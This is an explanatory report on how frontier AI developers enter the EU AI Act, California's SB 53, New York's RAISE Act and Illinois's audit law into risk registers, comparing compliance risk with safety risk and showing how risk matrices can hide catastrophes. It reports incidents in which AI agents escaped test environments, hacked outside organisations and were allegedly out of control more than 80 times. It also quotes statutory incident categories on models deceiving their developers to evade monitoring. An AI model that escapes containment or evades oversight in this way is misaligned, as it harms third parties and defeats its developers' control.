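# How AI companies record new laws in their risk registers: compliance risk and safety risk

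## What is a risk register, and where does a new law go in it?

A risk register is a company's internal list of things that could go wrong for it. Each entry describes one risk, scores it, lists what the company does about it and names the person who is responsible for it. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, treats the register as the main document for passing risk information from individual teams up to the executives who decide where money and attention go.

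Companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier developers, now have new laws to enter in their risk registers. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all impose duties on these companies and fines for breaches. Legislators passed these laws at least partly because they believed such models could do great damage. A company can therefore treat each law as a source of fines or as a warning from outsiders about what its products might do. It can record both in its register, but the usual habits of corporate risk management favour recording the fines.

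### The fields of an entry

Layouts vary by company, but a fairly full entry has nine fields. The first three are the cause, which is a condition that could lead to trouble; the event, which is what happens; and the consequence, which is the resulting damage. These terms are close to those of ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management. ERA's *Risk*, a glossary page on which the EU's railway agency reproduces the standard's terms, breaks a risk down into its sources, potential events, consequences and likelihood. An entry needs an event that can happen on a particular day, so neither "the AI Act" nor "bioweapons" is usable as one.

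The inherent score comes next. Temple University's *Enterprise Risk Management (ERM) Terminology* defines inherent risk as the level of risk before management acts to reduce it. Assessors usually rate likelihood and impact separately, and Quinn and colleagues multiply the two to get the exposure. COSO, a US body funded by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives, gives example scales from 1 to 5 in its guidance *Compliance Risk Management* (2020). A likelihood of 1 means less than once in ten years, and 5 means more than once a year. An impact of 1 means a loss under $1 million and no injuries, and 5 means a loss over $100 million or several deaths. COSO concedes that the inherent score is partly fictional, because people find it hard to picture a company with no controls at all and tend to assume normal or minimal ones.

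Controls are measures that make the event less likely or catch it sooner. The University of Minnesota's *Enterprise Risk Management Definitions & Common Terms* describes residual risk as the risk left after management has acted on likelihood or impact. The residual score takes the same form as the inherent score, and the difference between them is the company's estimate of how much its controls reduce the risk.

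The last three fields help the company act on the entry and keep it current. The owner is the person who must make sure the response happens. The key risk indicator is a measure that shows when the risk is rising and triggers a review at a set level. The review date is when somebody must reassess the entry, although COSO also calls for a review whenever the company's strategy, its technology or the rules change.

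The two entries below are invented. They use COSO's example scales, and the scores are guesses for the sake of illustration.

| Field | A new law | A dangerous model capability |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A state requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents by a deadline | A new model can guide a non-expert through hard steps in making a pathogen |
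| Event | The company reports an incident late or departs from its own framework | A user gets past the safeguards and uses the guidance in an attack |
| Consequence | Civil penalty, official inquiry, bad press | Many deaths; lawsuits and perhaps the end of the company |
| Inherent score | Likelihood 4 × impact 2 = 8 | Likelihood 2 × impact 5 = 10 |
| Controls | Incident log, legal review before release, staff training | Tests before release, filters on inputs and outputs, limits on access |
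| Residual score | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Owner | General counsel | Head of safety |
| Key risk indicator | Number of incident reports filed late | Rate at which testers get past the safeguards |
| Review date | Every quarter, and when the statute changes | Before every release |

The two columns overlap little, even though legislators may have written the law on the left because of the danger on the right. This is clearest in the indicators, since a count of late reports can stay at zero for years while the models become steadily more dangerous. COSO's own examples of compliance metrics, such as training completion rates and the time staff take to respond to an issue, are useful for checking how well the compliance programme runs, but they don't measure the hazard.

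### Compliance risk and safety risk

The definition of compliance risk closest to current corporate usage comes from banking. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Compliance and the compliance function in banks* (2005) defines it as "the risk of legal or regulatory sanctions, material financial loss, or loss to reputation" that follows when a bank breaks the laws, industry standards or codes of conduct that apply to it. The Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee, keeps nearly the same wording in its consolidated guidelines. Like the Basel definition, COSO's definition for companies in general treats a violation as the event, which matters because of the harm it could do to the organisation or its personnel.

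For an AI company, safety risk is the risk that its system harms people or property, whether or not anyone breaks a rule. The loss falls first on someone other than the company. Safety risk overlaps with compliance risk, but a company can have either without the other. A report filed late may hurt nobody, and a model may help to kill people even though its developer meets every legal duty.

The compliance literature does consider harm. COSO observes that most violations cause direct harm or could do so, and gives the example of a fire code. Breaking the code may bring only a small fine, but people may die in a fire, so an assessor who looks only at the fine has badly misjudged the risk. COSO's impact scale also has a health and safety column. But the scale treats harm as the result of a violation, so a danger that no rule or policy yet covers has no obvious way into the compliance inventory.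 COSO describes the column as covering employees, patients and customers, which leaves out members of the public who never used the product, although the same guidance elsewhere counts the general public among the possible victims.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision went a little further and told banks to observe the spirit of the law as well as its letter. It warned that a bank that fails to consider its effect on customers and markets may suffer bad publicity and a damaged reputation even if it has broken no law, but these are still losses to the bank.

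General definitions of risk are wider than any of this. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the text of ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017), a framework of twenty principles for companies of any size, similarly defines risk as the possibility that "events will occur and affect the achievement of strategy ...". Both definitions leave the choice of objectives to the company. If a developer makes "our models do not cause mass death" one of its objectives, it can enter a threat to that objective in its register and treat a new statute as information about that threat. Under the same definitions, a developer whose stated objectives are growth and lawful conduct will record the risk of a fine.

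So the separation comes mostly from the categories into which companies sort their risks, not from how ISO or COSO defines risk. Temple University lists the typical categories as strategic, operational, financial, compliance and reputational. Quinn and colleagues give a longer list that includes compliance, legal and legislative risk as separate types, and add that a company can easily extend it to other disciplines, such as safety. A new statute therefore fits three categories already on their list, while safety risk has no category of its own until a company adds one.

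### How the law reaches the lawyers

A company can record a law in its risk register before the law passes. According to COSO, most organisations include the risk of regulatory change in their top-level inventory, where a bill in a state legislature would be listed with risks from competitors and interest rates. Once the bill passes, the risk is that the company might fail to meet its new duties. The entry then moves into the compliance inventory, and often ranks lower. As an illustration, COSO suggests that perhaps two or three of a company's ten most significant compliance risks will also be among the ten most important for the company as a whole.

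Who owns a risk depends on the form in which the company learns about it. Lawyers take a new statute because someone has to work out what its definitions, thresholds and deadlines require. A model hazard first appears as a test result, which the people who ran the test are able to interpret. Each group keeps a list in its own terms. Quinn and colleagues recommend that each discipline record its own risks and that the company then combine the registers at a higher level, so in principle somebody near the top sees the law and the hazard together. By then they are separate entries with different owners, and that person would have to notice the connection without help.

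None of this guidance recommends the general counsel as owner. COSO prefers a compliance department separate from the legal one, because the two have different and sometimes conflicting responsibilities, and the Basel Committee wants a designated head of compliance with no direct business-line duties. COSO also acknowledges that in some organisations compliance is part of the legal department or reports to it. Judging by how companies in general organise themselves, this is probably the arrangement at a young AI company with many lawyers and few compliance staff, though a particular developer may do something else.

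The usual way to divide these responsibilities is the three lines model, which the IIA (2020), the professional body of internal auditors, issued as a revision of its older "three lines of defense". The first line consists of the teams that make and deliver the product. Radical Compliance's *IIA Unveils New Three Lines Model* describes the older version's first line as including research and development. The second line consists of the risk and compliance functions, which advise, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two independently of management and reports to the board. The IIA allows a company to blend the first two lines. An AI safety team is a natural example, since the same researchers may build a safeguard and judge whether it is good enough. The IIA is firm that responsibility for managing risk stays with the first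 line, so assigning a safety law to compliance staff does not relieve the people training the model of that responsibility.

### Three things a law can be

The law entry in the table describes the statute only as a set of things the company must do, with a penalty if it does not.

A law can also be evidence about a danger, because legislators and their advisers may have heard testimony or seen incidents that the company has not. COSO already advises compliance staff to read regulators' alerts for signs of emerging risk, and they could read a statute the same way. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more likely legislators were to pass the law if the danger is real than if it is not, since lobbying and short-lived alarm also produce laws. To use a law this way, the company would have to reopen the entry in the right-hand column and check whether its likelihood score is still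 right.

Finally, a law can be a control that also binds competitors. Controls cost money and slow work down, a trade-off COSO discusses, and a developer that delays a release for extra tests may lose ground to one that does not. If a statute requires the tests of every developer within its scope, each loses less ground to the others by running them. On this view, the law belongs in the controls field of the capability entry, and if it is repealed, the company should recalculate the residual score. A company that had recorded the law only as a compliance risk would instead delete that entry.

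### What outsiders can see

AI companies do not publish their risk registers, so outsiders cannot look up whether a developer lists SB 53 under legal risk, who owns the entry, or how it ranks against a biological hazard. Four kinds of public document can partly substitute for a register, but each is written for different readers than a register is.

- Securities filings contain risk factors, the warnings about material risks that US rules require for investors. They show which laws a company considers worth mentioning and what loss it associates with them. But lawyers draft them partly to protect the company from lawsuits, the harm that counts is harm to the investment, and a developer that has never offered securities to the public may have filed nothing.
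- Safety frameworks are developers' published accounts of how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass death or very large damage. They come closest to the right-hand column of the table. They set out what a company intends to do, which may differ from what it does, and they do not place the hazard in a ranking with its other business risks.
- Risk reports apply such a framework to particular models, with test results and a judgement about the remaining danger. Here the company is usually grading its own work, and it decides what to leave out for reasons of security or commercial secrecy.
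- Statutory disclosures are what the new laws themselves oblige developers to publish or to send to officials. Some of this material never becomes public. The rest has an awkward flaw as evidence: a company that describes a hazard because a statute requires the description may have had the hazard in its register for years, or may have written it up for the first time that week.

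## What do the three laws require, and what does a breach cost?

The EU AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require developers to write documents and hand them over. Some of these duties produce information about danger, because the developer has to run a test or report an event that it might otherwise have ignored or kept to itself. Others produce only evidence that the developer followed a procedure. Only information about danger gives a company a reason to change a hazard's score in its risk register.

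### The EU AI Act

The Act imposes duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models and place them on the EU market, with further duties for models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to be in this second group if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model lacks the capabilities that concern the EU, and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. Classification does not depend on revenue, so a small company with a very large model is in scope.

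Under the Act, systemic risk covers serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if they stem from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread at scale. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties, is more specific. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), independent experts wrote the code, and the EU published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also look for other risks.

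Article 53 applies to every provider. It requires technical documentation that the authorities can ask to see, information for companies that build the model into their own products, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The documentation must include the results of the model's evaluation, and the information for other companies must cover the model's capabilities and limits, so both can include information about its dangers. As far as catastrophic harm is concerned, the copyright policy and the training summary are almost entirely proof of conformity, since a provider can complete both without learning whether its model could, for example, help someone make a pathogen.

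Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk, and most of it concerns danger directly. Providers must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Even a company that treats the Act purely as a compliance matter learns about danger from evaluation and risk assessment, because it cannot complete the paperwork without test results. It also learns about danger from incident reports. The security duty is closer to proof of conformity, because a provider can show that its protections are in place without learning anything new about what the model can do.

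The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The code sets deadlines for its signatories: two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five after a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model), ten after a death, and fifteen after other serious harm. Signatories must also write a safety framework and, before release, send a report on the model's risks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The framework on its own shows conformity, while the model report should contain findings about the model's risks. A company that does not sign must still meet its duties under Article 55 and show by other means that it does.

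Article 101 of the EU AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* gives a higher maximum of €35 million or 7% of turnover, but that applies to practices the Act bans. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which might cost the provider more than any fine.

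### The first EU enforcement steps

Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties began.

The Commission used its powers within the month. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed to Euractiv that it had demanded information from leading developers (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked about safety, security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and could reveal information about danger. The other concerns compliance with copyright and transparency rules, and went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed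 summaries of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

Accounts of the requests differ on points that matter to a compliance team. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. Arab48 links the group of more than 30 companies to safety and security. Mondaq's account seems more reliable because it separates the two sets and explains why the AI Office chose these companies.

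It is also unclear whether the recipients had to reply. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but says that for some AI systems the AI Office can send a "simple" request that a company may leave unanswered, although a misleading answer can still bring a fine. Mätzler reports that the August requests were titled "Simple request for information". But Article 101 lists failure to comply with a request for information as a ground for fining providers of general-purpose models. On balance, a developer would be unwise to treat a reply as optional.

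The Commission did not name the recipients of the safety requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews, identifies two of them as OpenAI and Anthropic. It reports that the AI Office wrote to the two companies after their AI agents had hacked into outside organisations, because it found the documents that the companies had disclosed voluntarily insufficient. The Indian Express quotes a Commission official as saying that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public.

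Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). One likely reason for doubt is that the Act regulates models on the EU market, while the incidents happened during tests, in OpenAI's case partly with an unreleased model. According to Arab48, Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. In October the Commission was still reviewing companies' replies. A request for information does not establish a breach, so these first steps do not yet show what a breach costs in practice.

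### California's SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its full text, available in the policy database AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. The count includes later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers have some duties, but the act's civil penalties apply only to large ones.

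Unlike the EU, California sets numerical thresholds for harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by committing a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, and a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage.

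SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the resulting safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the danger from models that the company uses internally. The developer decides what the framework says about each subject. The framework is therefore mainly proof that the developer complies with the law, although a developer that sets a threshold and means to follow it has to test its models against it.

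The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Without this rule, a developer could quietly weaken a commitment it expected to break. A developer can still limit its legal exposure by promising little from the start.

A developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. All frontier developers must report such matters as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but readers can learn almost nothing about danger from this. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. These summaries do inform readers about danger, at least if the assessments were thorough. A developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety,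 but must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

Developers have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, if it results in death or bodily injury
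- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

The first three categories require actual harm. Amendments narrowed some of the categories in this way, according to a California State Assembly analysis. An AI agent that escapes from a test and breaks into another company's servers without injuring anyone would probably qualify only under the fourth category, and lawyers could dispute whether it did. Safety staff learn most from near misses because they are more common than disasters, but the mandatory reports will leave out many of them.

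Another duty partly fills the gap. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These summaries give the office information about danger in the period before release, when outsiders can see very little. Both the summaries and the incident reports are confidential. From 2027, however, the office must produce an annual report with anonymous, aggregated information about incidents, from which a developer may learn about incidents at its competitors.

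SB 53 also protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for warning the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern, and share the disclosures with officers and directors each quarter. Having the channel shows only that the developer complies with this requirement, but the concerns staff raise through it may be better information about danger than anything in the published documents.

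The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. The same Assembly analysis shows that an earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million. A large developer can incur a penalty by failing to publish or send a required document, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, failing to report an incident, or not following its own framework. Causing a catastrophe does not itself incur a penalty, so a developer that met all these requirements would owe nothing under SB 53 even if its model caused hundreds of deaths, although it would face claims under other laws.

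### What enforcement in California has looked like

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with a model release, weeks after the act took effect. OpenAI denied the accusation.

The state's larger case relies on older law. On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a July attack in which the company's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes but not SB 53. Some of the alleged conduct still resembles what SB 53 penalises. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards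 and failing to follow its internal policies. It also alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

No court has yet tested these allegations. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson also pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta had announced an investigation and served a subpoena in September. The state says OpenAI has not properly answered his questions.

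Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation. At that rate, 400 violations would equal SB 53's $1 million maximum, and the total depends on how a court counts them. The state also wants an order that forces OpenAI to change how it tests and monitors its models, and, according to the Associated Press, it wants the company to give up profits from the practices in question. SB 53 expressly leaves duties under other laws in place, so a risk register that prices a loss-of-control incident at SB 53's maximum could understate even the legal cost.

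### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one, so descriptions of the act from early 2026 can mislead. The state's current code, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), follows the new structure.

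Much of the amended text matches SB 53 almost word for word. Both laws use the same computing and revenue thresholds, the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, and the same rules for frameworks and transparency reports. The division between information about danger and proof of conformity is therefore much the same, and so is the weakness in reporting near misses. The act applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state.

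The most practical difference between New York's law and California's is that New York requires faster reporting. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. That period starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe one has, whichever is earlier. California's period starts when the developer discovers the incident. An early report is likely to contain less information, but New York lets the developer amend it later. Both states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger. A company that operates in both would probably build its procedures around New York's deadline.

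New York also requires a summary every three months of any assessment of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models. A developer that wants a different schedule needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it can set a reasonable schedule itself. New York's office can also make rules and may consider additional reporting requirements, such as on what happened after an incident.

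New York adds a duty that SB 53 lacks. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The company must list its names, addresses, contacts and main owners in the statement and renew it at least every two years. The filing only shows that the company has complied, yet this is the only condition in the act that outright bars a company from operating a model. A developer whose tests show serious danger must describe how it handles such results and follow its own framework, but the act itself sets no level of danger at which release becomes illegal.

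New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, on the same grounds as in California. After a hearing, the new office can impose a further $1,000 per day for failing to file a disclosure statement or to correct false information in one. The act creates no private right to sue. Unlike California's law, it also does not protect whistleblowers, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

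### Audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the California and New York laws, mainly by requiring a yearly audit by an independent third party. Large developers must commission the first audit from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the law begins to apply to them if that is later. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor checks compliance with the act's framework requirements, so an audit mainly yields proof of compliance. It could still uncover danger if the auditor finds that a company skipped a promised test. According to a summary by the software vendor Carahsoft, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, the company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and penalties match New York's. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the incident reporting deadlines as 72 hours,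 or 24 hours if danger is imminent. Illinois also requires an anonymous reporting channel with monthly and quarterly updates. California's SB 53 already requires such a channel, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents Illinois's as an advance on California.

### The three laws compared

| | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
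| Who is in scope | All providers; extra duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only with revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds as SB 53, for models with a link to New York |
| Named harm | Systemic risk, with no numerical minimum | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | Same as SB 53 |
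| What to publish | Summary of training content | Safety framework; transparency report for each new model | Same as SB 53 |
| What to report, and when | Serious incidents without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Critical safety incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent; internal-use assessments every three months | Critical safety incidents in 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent; internal-use assessments every three months; disclosure statement at least every two years |
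| Who enforces it | European Commission, through the AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general; Department of Financial Services for disclosure statements |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 per day over disclosure statements |
| Duties that yield information about danger | Model evaluation, risk assessment, incident reports | Risk assessment summaries, incident reports, internal-use summaries, whistleblower disclosures | Same as SB 53, without whistleblower disclosures |
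| Duties that yield mainly proof of conformity | Copyright policy, training summary, security measures | Safety framework, general part of the transparency report | Same as SB 53, plus the disclosure statement |

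## How does the scoring method decide which risk looks larger?

A company can score a risk by what it would cost the company or by the harm it would do to other people. The first method counts a fine in full because the company pays all of it. A catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the company, and the first method counts only the part of that harm that the company would pay for.

### A worked example

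This example uses an invented developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion, and all the probabilities below are also invented. The EU AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion for this developer, while SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.002% of its turnover. In this example, a catastrophe causes $1 billion in property damage, the threshold in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, and the developer has to pay for all of it.

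The simplest score is expected cost, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss. If the developer estimates a 5% chance of the full EU fine in a given year, the expected cost is $75 million. If it estimates a 0.5% chance of the catastrophe, the expected cost is $5 million. The fine scores fifteen times as high, and the harm from the catastrophe would have to reach $15 billion for the two scores to be equal.

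The score distorts SB 53 in the opposite direction. Even with a 20% chance of a maximum penalty, the expected cost is only $200,000, so an executive who sorts the register by this score may never read that far down, even though the law is about catastrophes. The EU entry is the same size whether the developer omitted a summary of training content or never checked if its model could help someone make a weapon. Both scores depend on how legislators set the penalties and are a poor measure of the danger.

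### A ceiling is not an expected fine

The $75 million figure assumes that any fine would be the largest the Act allows, while the $1 billion figure is the least property damage that SB 53 counts as a catastrophe. The example therefore compares the worst fine with one of the mildest catastrophes, and the result is sensitive to these assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Expected cost of EU fine | Expected cost of catastrophe |
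|---|---|---|
| None | $75 million | $5 million |
| Chance of the full fine is 1% | $15 million | $5 million |
| Average fine is $100 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Chance of catastrophe is 2% | $75 million | $20 million |
| Catastrophe costs the company $20 billion | $75 million | $100 million |
| Average fine is $100 million and catastrophe costs $20 billion | $5 million | $100 million |

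So scoring by expected cost doesn't always make the fine look like the larger risk. But an assessor can look up the maximum fine in the statute and has no comparable figure for the catastrophe. The assessor could easily enter that maximum in the register and forget that the actual fine may be lower.

### Counting harm to outsiders

Now suppose that the catastrophe would also kill 1,000 people, and that the developer records harm to outsiders on a separate scale.

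| Entry | Chance in a year | Expected cost to the company | Expected harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full EU fine | 5% | $75 million | None from the fine itself |
| Catastrophe | 0.5% | $5 million | 5 deaths and $5 million of damage |
| Maximum SB 53 penalty | 20% | $200,000 | None from the penalty itself |

On the outsiders' scale, the catastrophe ranks first and fines don't count, because a fine only moves money from the company to a public budget. A breach can still matter to outsiders if it makes a catastrophe more likely, as skipping a required test may do. The developer should then raise the probability in the second row.

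The developer might prefer a single ranking. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance *Safety Risk Matrices* allows one grid to cover harm to people and financial loss if the user can express both in common units such as money. Suppose the developer values a life at an illustrative $10 million. The catastrophe then does $11 billion of harm, and its expected harm is $55 million, still less than the fine's $75 million. The two would be equal if the catastrophe killed 1,400 people. Putting a price on deaths makes the catastrophe count for much more, but a large enough fine can still outrank it.

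### What happens on a grid

Many companies multiply band numbers for likelihood and impact, or read a colour off a grid called a risk matrix, rather than multiplying percentages by dollars.

The full EU fine would happen about once in twenty years, so on COSO's example scales it scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, which multiply to 5. The catastrophe would happen about once in two hundred years and also scores 1 × 5 = 5. The SB 53 penalty would happen about once in five years and scores 2 or 3 for likelihood and 2 for impact, which multiply to 4 or 6. The SB 53 penalty might therefore get the highest score even though it has the lowest expected cost.

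Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that such results are a general problem. Typical grids can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases fewer than 10%. They can give the same rating to very different risks, and a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. Coarse bands are one cause. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that when each band covers values ten times as large as the band below, risks within a single cell can differ by a factor of 100.

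Cox used a four-cell grid to prove that risk ratings can do worse than chance, and Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) repeat the proof in a test on public health data. The grid divides frequency and severity into low and high halves. It rates a hazard low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, split at 0.5, and frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 has a risk (frequency times severity) of 0.14, and the grid rates it low. A hazard with severity 0.7 and frequency 0.05 has a risk of 0.035, but the grid rates it medium. The ratings can be "worse than useless", in Cox's words, when severe events are rare and mild ones common, as with catastrophes and late reports.

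The same error can occur with physical hazards. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. A US military grid rates the weekly spill higher, although the smaller, more frequent leak loses 52.5 pounds a week. In both examples the grid overrates the rarer and more severe event, so Cox's general argument doesn't show that grids favour fines over catastrophes. That bias comes from more specific features of the grid.

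Some scoring scales put every outcome above a certain severity in the same top category. An example in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives the highest severity score to a single death or to more than $10 million of financial damage. COSO's top band starts at several deaths or $100 million. On either scale, an accident that kills ten people gets the same impact score as one that kills ten million. The UK Ministry of Defence asks for risk matrix axes that cover every outcome considered possible. A company could do this fairly easily, since six bands cover the range from one death to a million if each is ten times the last.

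A harder problem lies in the lowest band for likelihood. Cox set out three conditions for a sensible grid, which Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains step by step:

- Every risk with the top priority is larger than every risk with the bottom priority.
- A small rise in probability and impact never takes a risk straight from the bottom priority to the top.
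- Equal risks get equal priority, as far as a grid permits, at the two extremes.

Every cell in the lowest likelihood row must therefore have the bottom priority, and no cell in the row above can have the top one. The lowest row extends down to a probability of zero, so even its most severe cell contains some risks close to zero. A catastrophe with a 0.5% chance per year would fall in that row on COSO's scale, and a grid that met Cox's conditions would give it the bottom priority no matter how many people it might kill.

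A company can colour the low-likelihood, high-impact corner of its risk matrix red anyway. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other safety-critical industries, similarly suggests that a developer could give consequence more weight than likelihood because catastrophic risks from AI are so uncertain. The ranking would no longer follow probability times impact, but it would at least draw attention to the catastrophic risk.

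A company can also make a danger look smaller by splitting it across several rows. The UK Ministry of Defence calls this "accident splitting" and warns that each part will appear to carry less risk than the whole. Suppose a developer expects some catastrophe from its models once in eight years. On COSO's scales this scores 2 × 5 = 10. If the developer divides it into two equally likely entries, one for biological weapons and one for cyberattacks, each would happen once in sixteen years and score 1 × 5 = 5, though the overall danger is the same. The developer may split the entry in good faith, since the two dangers need different experts and probably have different owners. It can't add the scores back together, because users of a grid cannot aggregate risks, according to the international standard on risk assessment techniques, as reported by Vatanpour and colleagues.

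Vatanpour and colleagues tested a grid on twelve infections that can spread through blood transfusions. Risks in the low-risk cells differed by a factor of 1,000, but the real infections in the medium cells did carry more risk than those in the low ones. This order was reversed only in artificial cases, which the researchers added from a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that the practical problem was limited, and that grids should inform decisions but not determine them. This is a fair defence of grids in medicine, but it helps AI developers less, because the researchers had records of how often donors carried each infection and no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes.

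### Harm the company would never pay for

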